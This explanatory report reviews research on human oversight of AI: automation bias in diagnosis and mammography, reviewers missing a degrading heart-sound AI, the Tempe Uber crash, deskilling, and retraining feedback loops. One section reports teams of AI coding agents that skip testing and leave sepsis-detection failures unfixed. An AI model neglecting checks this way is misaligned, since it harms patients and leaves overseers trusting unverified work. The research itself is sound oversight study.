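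When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it put the same wrong diagnosis first in 56% of consultations, compared with 39% for physicians who could not see it. Most of the agreement therefore probably came from misleading cases that physicians and the software would get wrong independently. The remaining 17 percentage points may reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, but could also be due to chance.

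The assistant was still useful overall. Physicians included the right diagnosis among their three best guesses in 75% of consultations with it and 62% without it. However, one of the researchers works for the company that makes the software, and the physicians without it could not look anything up, which they could do in a real clinic.

### An AI system that got steadily worse

Reviewers may also fail to notice that a system they know has changed. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 participants: 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in testing.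 In the experiment, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Even 81% was poor, because the AI alone would have scored 90%. Under the review rule, participants must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of the AI's correct answers, depending on how often they caught its one mistake. In the later blocks, they corrected enough of the AI's errors to do better than it would have alone, but accepted so many others that they did worse than people working without it.

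Only six participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Half the participants gave an answer before seeing the AI's, and their confidence in those first answers fell even though the answers did not become significantly less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants mistakenly doubted themselves instead of the AI.

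The difficulty may be partly arithmetic. A reviewer who never learns the right answers can detect a failing AI only by noticing that it disagrees with them more often. The table gives the expected number of disagreements in ten recordings for two hypothetical reviewers whose errors are independent of the AI's.

| AI's accuracy | Reviewer who is right 70% of the time | Reviewer who is right 95% of the time |
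|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0% | 7.0 | 9.5 |

When the AI's accuracy drops from 90% to 60%, the better reviewer sees disagreements roughly triple. The weaker reviewer sees about one extra disagreement per ten recordings, which is easy to attribute to a run of difficult cases.

Every participant went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline. It is unlikely to be the main cause, at least for the participants who gave first answers, because the accuracy of those answers stayed stable. In the last block, the researchers also paired each heart sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra sign of a malfunction, so the results of that block reflect both the mismatch and an AI that was always wrong. The mismatch should have made the malfunction easier to notice, but most participants still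 didn't report it.

### Should the person judge first?

Having people answer before they see the AI's recommendation is meant to keep them thinking for themselves. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, it didn't improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the group that judged first scored 52%, while the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. With 24 people in each group and a difference of little more than one recording per person, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it doesn't support the idea that judging first protects people from a failing AI.

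The order has mattered in other studies. Schlicker and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which techniques of this kind reduced over-reliance. In the alien-medicine puzzles of Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure who saw the advice first accepted more of the poor recommendations. The heart-sound participants may have given up their first answers too readily because they were only moderately confident in them and believed the AI was 96% accurate.

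In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They then saw the AI's assessment, could revise their own, and were asked why they made any changes. Changes to ratings were fairly evenly divided among cases where the AI had pointed out something the residents had overlooked, cases where they trusted it more than themselves, and cases where the reason was unclear. When they changed only their confidence, it was mostly because they trusted the AI. An overlooked finding is a good reason to revise a rating, but trust alone doesn't help if the AI is wrong.

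When reviewers make their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer, this also leaves a record of how often they and the AI disagree, which a hospital could analyse for signs of a failing model. If they see the AI's answer first, nobody can tell afterwards what they would have decided alone.

### Wrong advice and experienced readers

Experience protects people from automation bias only to some extent. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

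| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall accuracy on the 40 mammograms (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The suggestions alone were right on 70% of these 40 mammograms. By this rough calculation, the two less experienced groups made the results worse, and the very experienced group barely improved them. All three groups misread 18% to 20% of the mammograms that came with correct suggestions, and they differed mainly in how many wrong suggestions they caught. However, the experiment compared readings with right and wrong suggestions and had no comparison without suggestions. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to read, automation bias explains less of the gap in accuracy.

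In an eye-tracking study reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. They also looked at the cancer less often and for less time. The AI's miss evidently influenced where they searched as well as how they interpreted what they saw, so asking such a reader to think harder about the final answer would probably do little good.

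Very experienced readers did better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested false alarms about aneurysms (weak bulges in the brain's blood vessels). Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans as normal without the AI but only 23% when it falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal in both conditions. Each group provided only 30 readings per condition, so this doesn't show that false marks never mislead experts. Dismissing a mark on something harmless may also be easier than finding a cancer that nobody has marked.

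Reading images with AI can also work well. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI-supported programme found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI. This is a clear success by the review rule, because the programme caught more cancers without wrongly suspecting more healthy women. MASAI used a real and fairly accurate AI system, whereas the one in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment was designed to be wrong on 30% of the 40 test mammograms.

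### When people and AI do better together

Laboratory experiments that give reviewers wrong advice show how badly they can perform, but not how they usually perform. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two did better alone.

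The average conceals two opposite patterns. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced its performance by 0.54. Two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
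| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. For example, people who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. This is a problem for human oversight, because organisations have the most reason to use an AI model when it outperforms their staff, which is also when staff are least able to correct it.

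A trial that Sánchez describes shows the same problem with open-ended diagnosis. Physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, and as models improve, the gap between the model and its reviewer is likely to grow, as is the harm from rejecting its correct answers.

People may do better once they learn which answers to trust. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had analysed. The typical study gave each participant about 30 cases in a single session and never told them whether they had been right. Only ten papers included such feedback, and they tended to report better results.

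The difference between studies with and without feedback was clearest when the AI explained its answers. With explanations and feedback, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two working alone by about 0.30 standard deviations, though this estimate was uncertain. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two by 0.31 standard deviations. An explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing until people have seen how often such explanations are wrong. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback, so other differences between the studies could account for the result. Clinicians also can't count on prompt feedback, because a diagnosis may take weeks to confirm.

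### Does relying on AI wear skills away?

The review rule treats a reviewer's skill as fixed. If long use of AI reduced the share of errors a reviewer caught from 80% to 60%, the reviewer of a system that is 98% accurate could spoil only 1.2% of correct outputs, rather than 1.6%, before review added more errors than it removed.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists. They found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards when they worked without it. If skill loss caused the whole drop, they were missing adenomas in about one in five patients in whom they would previously have found one.

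*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had lost skill. The result is a good reason to measure unaided performance regularly, but it does not yet prove that unaided performance declines.

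Controlled experiments give clearer evidence about people who are still learning a task or solving unfamiliar problems. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks including mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved results at first, but people who then had to work without it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. People who found the puzzles hard were presumably more likely to ask, so this comparison may exaggerate the damage.

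The damage seems to depend on how people use the AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people handed less of their thinking to an AI assistant when they received feedback on how they were using it. For an experienced clinician, the equivalent might be doing some cases alone. Schlicker and colleagues point out that judging a case before seeing the AI's answer may also preserve skill, even if it doesn't improve the immediate decision.

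### The Tempe crash, second by second

Catching an error takes both skill and attention, and a reviewer may lack either. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the final seconds before the crash.

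| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 | It classifies her as a vehicle again, at first stationary and then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
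| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It reclassifies her as an unknown object, now partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | A warning sounds as the software starts a plan to slow down gradually |
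| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel, with the car travelling at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the software misinterpreted the data. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it kept treating a person walking steadily across the road as something that had just appeared. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The later stages used the resulting predictions without checking them independently, and those predictions showed a clear road until the last second and a half.

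Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In Tempe, the pause used up five-sixths of the time left before the collision. When it ended, the software could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limits, and its design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of an impact. The operator received no warning until the pause was over.

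The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down, and had looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. But the operator had already completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and it is hard to keep watching when nothing goes wrong for long stretches.

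Nobody was watching the operator either. Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars in the autumn of 2017. It recorded video of its operators but rarely reviewed it, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched this operator's recordings before the crash.

Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had also fitted it with automatic emergency braking as an independent safeguard, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. It did so because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done less well, but it would not have depended on the Uber software's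 changing classifications or on the operator's attention.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Uber's engineers had relied on the operator to handle emergencies that the software could not, but the operator behaved as though the software would handle them. Before resuming testing, Uber made the software keep an object's previous positions, removed the pause and left Volvo's braking system on. It also put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

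### AI teams in which nobody checks the whole

Like people, AI agents can leave a problem to others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming task to a single AI agent and to a team of nine, made up of a project manager and eight coders. All ran on the same Anthropic model, and the researchers repeated the comparison with five different models.

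The agents had to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. It had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500. No design could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average to $1,445.

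The teams' software caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models. Reviews by dedicated agents, the other coders or the manager did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to examine the safety of the whole system.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams running Mythos Preview were less likely than a single agent to run the finished software on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and, if they discovered this, to try to fix it. Each coder could finish its own module properly without any agent finding out what the modules did together.

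The next table compares other arrangements with the ordinary team, averaged over the five models. The last column shows the gain that remains after controlling for whether any agent tested the software, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain in sensitivity (percentage points) | Gain not explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
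| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The manager made one coder, the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and gave it authority to change any file. Most of the safety lead's benefit came from testing and from finding and fixing problems. The document that the manager wrote before dividing up the work hardly affected those behaviours, but it probably made each coder more cautious. Only the safety lead and the document together worked reliably across models. Neither telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system nor requiring coders to report concerns to the manager closed the gap.

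The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the remedy. The researchers randomly assigned the arrangements but only observed whether agents tested the software, and they used another Claude model to identify these behaviours in the transcripts. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the difference between a single agent and a team. A safety lead alone gained 1.5 points on this task, compared with 8.5 for a lead and a document together. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest on this one, at 3 points. A team's good result on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its safety on another.

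## What happens when the system's actions change the data used to judge it?

Once clinicians act on a model's predictions, the hospital's records include the results of those actions. Analysts then use those records to evaluate and retrain the model, so the model can look inaccurate because acting on its predictions helped patients, or accurate because acting on them harmed patients.

### A model that looks wrong because it works

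Suppose a model flags 200 patients and estimates that each has a 40% risk of deteriorating. Without extra treatment, 80 of them would deteriorate. The alerts lead to treatment that halves the risk, so only 40 do. An analyst who compares the 80 predicted events with the 40 observed ones will conclude that the model overestimates risk by a factor of two.

If the hospital retrains the model on these records, it will predict a 20% risk for similar patients. The hospital sends alerts only at 30% or more, so the next 200 patients trigger none. Staff give no extra treatment, and 80 patients deteriorate. Retraining on those records raises the prediction back to 40%, and the cycle repeats.

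| Period | Predicted risk | Alerts | Events among 200 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 40 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 80 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 40 |
| 4 | 20% | No | 80 |

As in the earlier calculations, a delayed correction causes the swings, and here the delay is a whole retraining period. Retraining on all past records instead of only the latest ones doesn't solve the problem, because the predicted risk then hovers around the 30% threshold and about half the periods still pass without alerts.

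In *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) say that any retraining of Sepsis Watch, a model in Duke University Hospital's emergency department, will have to account for feedback loops. The model's inputs include antibiotics and lactate tests, so an alert that prompts a physician to order a test can also change the next hour's prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a feature feedback loop and distinguishes it from an outcome feedback loop, in which a decision changes the outcome that the model later learns from.

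### A prediction that makes itself come true

Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example of the opposite problem, involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient doesn't receive it and dies. The same happens to similar patients until 2025, when the hospital retrains the model and it predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients.

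In the first example, the hospital at least sees events rise every second period. Here it sees nothing unusual, because it has stopped treating these patients and no longer learns whether treatment works. Even if better machines had raised survival with ECMO to 30%, the records would still show no survivors in this group, as the model predicts.

### How strongly predictions affect outcomes

Both examples fit an equation from Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. Let *s* be the part of the risk that does not depend on the model, and let β measure how strongly the current prediction changes the outcome. In the simplest case, retraining gives

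next prediction = *s* + β × current prediction

β is negative when predictions defeat themselves, as when a traffic forecast sends so many drivers to a quiet road that it jams. It is positive when predictions fulfil themselves, as when a video site expects people to watch a video for a long time and therefore displays it prominently.

Suppose clinicians treat patients in proportion to their predicted risk, with *s* = 40% and β = −0.5. Successive predictions are 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, eventually settling at about 26.7%. With plain retraining, predictions settle only if β is between −1 and 1, so β acts as the gain. In the first example, the alert threshold prevented settling because a small change in the prediction switched treatment fully on or off.

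Even a prediction that has settled can mislead. The 26.7% figure is correct for these patients under current care, but their risk without the extra treatment is still 40%. A manager who saw the lower figure and switched off the alerts would put them in danger. Self-fulfilling predictions can instead overstate the underlying risk. If *s* is 10% and β is 0.8, the prediction settles at 50%, five times the risk that doesn't depend on the model.

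Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions during training can make retraining settle even when β is above 1. The resulting numbers are no longer correct probabilities, but analysts can convert them if they know β, which they can calculate from two rounds of retraining. In the example, the prediction first fell by 20 points and then rose by 10, so β is 10 ÷ (−20) = −0.5, and *s* is 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 40%. This gives the untreated risk without withholding treatment from anyone, but it requires plenty of data and fails if the patients or the clinicians' response to predictions changed between rounds.

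### Better accuracy and worse care

Harm can go unnoticed even if nobody retrains the model. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that a model used to guide treatment can harm patients while its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks them, stays the same or improves.

Their example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those with the best chance of living six months, as predicted by a model. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most. The table uses invented numbers.

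| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing (of 100) | 60 | 60 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing (of 100) | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model looks better because the gap between the two groups has widened.

Let *f*(*x*) be the predicted survival of patients with feature *x*, and suppose the hospital treats them only if *f*(*x*) is above a threshold λ. Their true survival is *p*₁(*x*) with treatment and *p*₀(*x*) without it. If the hospital used to treat everyone, the new policy harms any below-threshold group with *p*₁(*x*) > *p*₀(*x*). If treatment helps both groups, the AUROC cannot fall, because only the group with the worse forecast loses treatment.

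The second result concerns calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk go on to have the event. If the same model is calibrated both before and after deployment, *f*(*x*) equals the patients' true risk under both the old policy and the new one. Stable calibration, which hospitals usually regard as a sign that a model is working well, therefore means here that the model has not changed anyone's risk. Either the patients receive the same treatment as before, or the change in treatment makes no difference to them.

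Both proofs assume one yes-or-no treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and a feature with only two values. They also assume that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, that clinicians follow the threshold exactly, and that the mix of patients stays the same. A real model has many inputs, so benefits and harms could cancel out among patients with the same predicted risk. The calibration result is therefore less strict in practice. But in numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models with rising AUROC even with ordinary-sized treatment effects.

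Under these assumptions, the meaning of a change in AUROC depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now.

| Patients treated under the model | Patients treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at high risk | None | Harm | Benefit |
| Those at high risk | All | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a good outlook | None | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a good outlook | All | Harm | Benefit |

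Most hospital warning systems resemble the first row, so a falling AUROC may be a good sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could change how we interpret poor results, such as those of the first Epic Sepsis Model at the University of Michigan. But it is unlikely to explain much of the Michigan result. For that model's true sensitivity to be even 50%, rather than the measured 33%, its alerts would have had to prevent 866 cases of sepsis, more than the 843 they correctly flagged.

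### Retraining in simulated intensive care

These proofs show what can happen but not how large the effect would be. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) estimated its size in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict deaths, and simulated its use in the next. They changed a chosen share of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals, as if alerts had saved those patients. They then retrained the model on the altered records and reset its threshold to catch 90% of deaths.

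Even when alerts saved only 5% of these patients, the first retraining reduced specificity from 44% to 27%. Out of 1,000 patients who survived, the model would wrongly flag 730 instead of 560. The published version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), reports that the death model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. These losses are relative, so the fall from 44% to 27% counts as 39%. That figure is the most quoted, but it comes from an unusually bad round. Averaged over all rounds of retraining, with the same 5% of patients saved, specificity fell from 60% to 48%, a relative loss of 20%.

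The loss is still surprisingly large given how few records changed. One reason may be that Vaid and colleagues also changed 1% of correctly predicted survivals to deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglected because of a low score. A model can hardly predict such deaths, so the threshold has to be much lower to catch 90% of all deaths. Part of the loss may therefore come from this assumption about neglect rather than from the model's success.

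In a second simulation, using one model reduced the specificity of another. The first model predicted kidney injury, and its use prevented some of the deaths that would have followed. When it prevented 5% of the injuries it correctly predicted, a new model trained on those records to predict death had a specificity of 58% instead of 63%. When it prevented half of them, the new model's specificity was 54%.

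In a third simulation, staff used both models at once, and acting on one prediction invalidated the patient's other prediction. When staff acted on 75% of correct warnings, the share of predictions that were both valid and correct fell from 45% to 33% for kidney injury and from 49% to 35% for death. Counting every such prediction as invalid is a strict assumption, since a treatment for the kidneys may barely change a patient's risk of death. Systems that recalculate scores every few minutes would also replace old predictions quickly. Vaid and colleagues recommend issuing new predictions after every change in treatment, which can require new blood tests.

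### Keeping track of whom the model affected

The simplest remedy is to record whether clinicians acted on each prediction. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urged hospitals to start doing this promptly. Balcarcel and colleagues say this record can also help explain why a model seems to become less accurate. Keeping it requires new software for delivering alerts, and Vaid and colleagues say hospitals would have to stop using their models until they had that software. A record of clicks would also miss a physician who dismisses an alert but then watches the patient more closely.

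With such a record, analysts can remove the affected patients before retraining, or add an input that marks them. Vaid and colleagues tried both, and neither fully restored the lost specificity. Removing the affected patients takes out many of those at high risk, so the model has fewer examples of what it is supposed to detect. Models given the extra input relied on it too heavily and did worse on new patients.

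Analysts can judge the model using only the flagged patients who received no extra treatment, since treatment hasn't altered their outcomes. But clinicians choose whom to treat, and the patients they leave untreated are usually healthier. Suppose the model flags 200 patients and predicts an average risk of 40% without treatment. Half look unwell and have a 60% risk, and half look well and have a 20% risk, so the prediction is correct. Clinicians treat 80 of the patients who look unwell and 20 of those who look well. The 100 untreated patients have an average risk of only 28%, so the model appears to overestimate risk when judged on them alone.

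| | Flagged | Untreated | Events among the untreated | Weight | Weighted events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look unwell | 100 | 20 | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| Look well | 100 | 80 | 16 | 1.25 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 28 | | 80 |

Among the 100 untreated patients, 28 have the event, so the model appears to overestimate risk even though it is exactly right. Weighting the untreated patients corrects this. One in five patients who look unwell goes untreated, so each untreated patient in that group counts five times. Four in five of those who look well go untreated, so each untreated patient in that group counts 1.25 times. The weighted total is 80 events in 200 patients, or 40%.

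This method works only if the records show which patients looked unwell, but clinicians often don't record that impression. Every kind of patient must also have some chance of going untreated. If clinicians treated 99 of the 100 patients who looked unwell, the one remaining patient would have to represent all 100. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) note in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* that this problem becomes more likely as a model becomes more accurate. They add that the hospital can't monitor the model this way until it has learned, over a period of normal use, how clinicians choose whom to treat.

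### A chart that adds up small errors

A hospital also needs to know when a previously accurate model starts to fail. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) develops a cumulative-sum chart for this purpose. In the simplest version, an analyst takes each untreated patient in turn, subtracts the predicted risk from the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for none), and adds the result to a running total.

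While the model is accurate, the total wanders around zero. If the model predicts 20% but the true risk has risen to 30%, the total climbs by about 0.1 per patient. After 100 patients it has risen by about 10, whereas chance alone would typically move it by about 4. The chart raises an alarm if the total has climbed too far since any earlier point. The analyst sets the limit by simulating many runs in which nothing has changed and choosing a value that gives, say, a 10% chance of a false alarm.

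The chart needs no weights if, apart from chance, clinicians' treatment decisions depend only on the prediction and other recorded information. It also needs none if the difference between untreated patients and the rest stays constant. In the table above, untreated patients had a risk of 28% when the average for all flagged patients was 40%. If that 12-point gap never changed, a rise from 28% to 38% among untreated patients would correctly show that the risk for all flagged patients had gone up by 10 points. But the gap will probably change as clinicians come to trust the model more or less.

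When clinicians trust a model too much, the alarm that it is failing can also come later. In one simulation, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, so the monitoring chart covered mainly low-risk patients. When the model began to fail mostly for high-risk patients, the chart took much longer to detect it than when clinicians ignored the model. Retraining also delayed alarms, and after a large change the typical alarm came 80 patients later than without retraining. After a small change, the chart raised an alarm in fewer than half the runs, often because retraining had already corrected the model, which makes a late alarm harmless.

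Feng and colleagues tried the chart on past records from a San Francisco hospital, using a model that predicted nausea after surgery. Monitoring began in December 2019. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and indicated that the change had started in May. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who was having surgery, and the virus may have affected patients' health. The chart could not show which of these factors were responsible, so a hospital that uses one also needs staff to investigate its alarms.

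In a later simulation of a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital, Feng and colleagues compared six such charts with a simple one that ignored the effects of treatment. The simple chart was sometimes the fastest to detect a fault and sometimes among the slowest. The most reliable charts checked for overconfident predictions in any group of patients instead of tracking average accuracy. But their alarms are harder to interpret and may come from a very small group.

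### Withholding some alerts at random

If a computer decides at random which alerts to withhold, the untreated patients no longer differ systematically from the others. The randomised trials of warning systems did this for whole wards or for individual patients. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose randomising predictions before a hospital even builds a model, to find out whether they affect outcomes. If the event rates are *a* with one prediction and *b* with the other, the number of patients needed in each group is about

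*N* = 3.84 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] ÷ [2(*a* − *b*)²]

In the first example, *a* is 40% and *b* is 20%, so *N* is about 41. A study of this size would miss the effect about half the time, because the formula gives the size at which the expected difference is only just statistically significant. A study with the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect needs about 82 patients per group. Withholding alerts from 82 patients would lead to about 16 events that treatment could have prevented. If the event is death, few ethics committees would accept that once they knew the alerts worked.

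Detecting small effects requires far larger groups. Distinguishing an event rate of 4% from 3.5% takes about 11,000 patients per group by the same formula. The method also assumes that predictions affect everyone similarly. If they helped some patients and harmed others, the effects could cancel out and the test would find nothing.

A hospital could instead always withhold a tenth of its alerts, so that it continues to collect data on untreated patients for retraining. In the first example, that means 20 patients and about four preventable events per period. An estimate of untreated risk from 20 patients would typically be off by about 11 percentage points, so the hospital would have to combine data from many periods. Withholding alerts is easier to justify where staff already receive more alerts than they can answer, because some patients would get no response anyway.

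Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising whole wards, which directly tests whether patients do better with the model. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

### Predicting the outcome under each treatment

Much of the confusion arises because a single number, such as "40% risk", doesn't specify what care the patient will receive. A model can make two predictions, for example 40% without extra treatment and 20% with it. If staff then treat such patients and 20% have the event, the second prediction was right and there is no error for retraining to correct. Balcarcel and colleagues call this prediction under intervention.

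Predicting survival both with and without treatment also helps clinicians decide whom to treat, because a high risk of death doesn't always mean that treatment will help. ECMO may be futile for a patient with end-stage heart failure who can't have a heart transplant, but useful for a stem-cell recipient with the same risk of death. Doctors who saw both predictions could see which patient ECMO was more likely to help.

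The method needs data that is hard to get, ideally from randomised trials. Without trials, analysts have to assume that the records contain every important reason why clinicians treated one patient and not another. The method also doesn't work once a hospital has stopped treating a group. In the ECMO example, no stem-cell recipient received ECMO after 2020, so the newer records can't be used to predict their survival with it. Clinicians would have to treat some of these patients with ECMO again, preferably in a trial.

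### Why retraining helped in an emergency department

Retraining is meant to correct drift, a change over time in the patients or practice around a model that makes its outputs less accurate. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested retraining in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, using a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. They trained the model on 133,814 visits to a hospital in Western Australia in 2016 and 2017, then tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023.

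Without retraining, the predicted number of beds was off by an average of 7.4 a day. Retraining every three months or every six worked about equally well, with average errors between 4.0 and 4.5. The AUROC would not have shown the problem, because the original model's average was higher in the test years (0.875) than in training (0.860). Retraining slowed the decline in the accuracy of bed predictions but did not stop it, possibly because each round used all the old records, which gave recent changes little weight.

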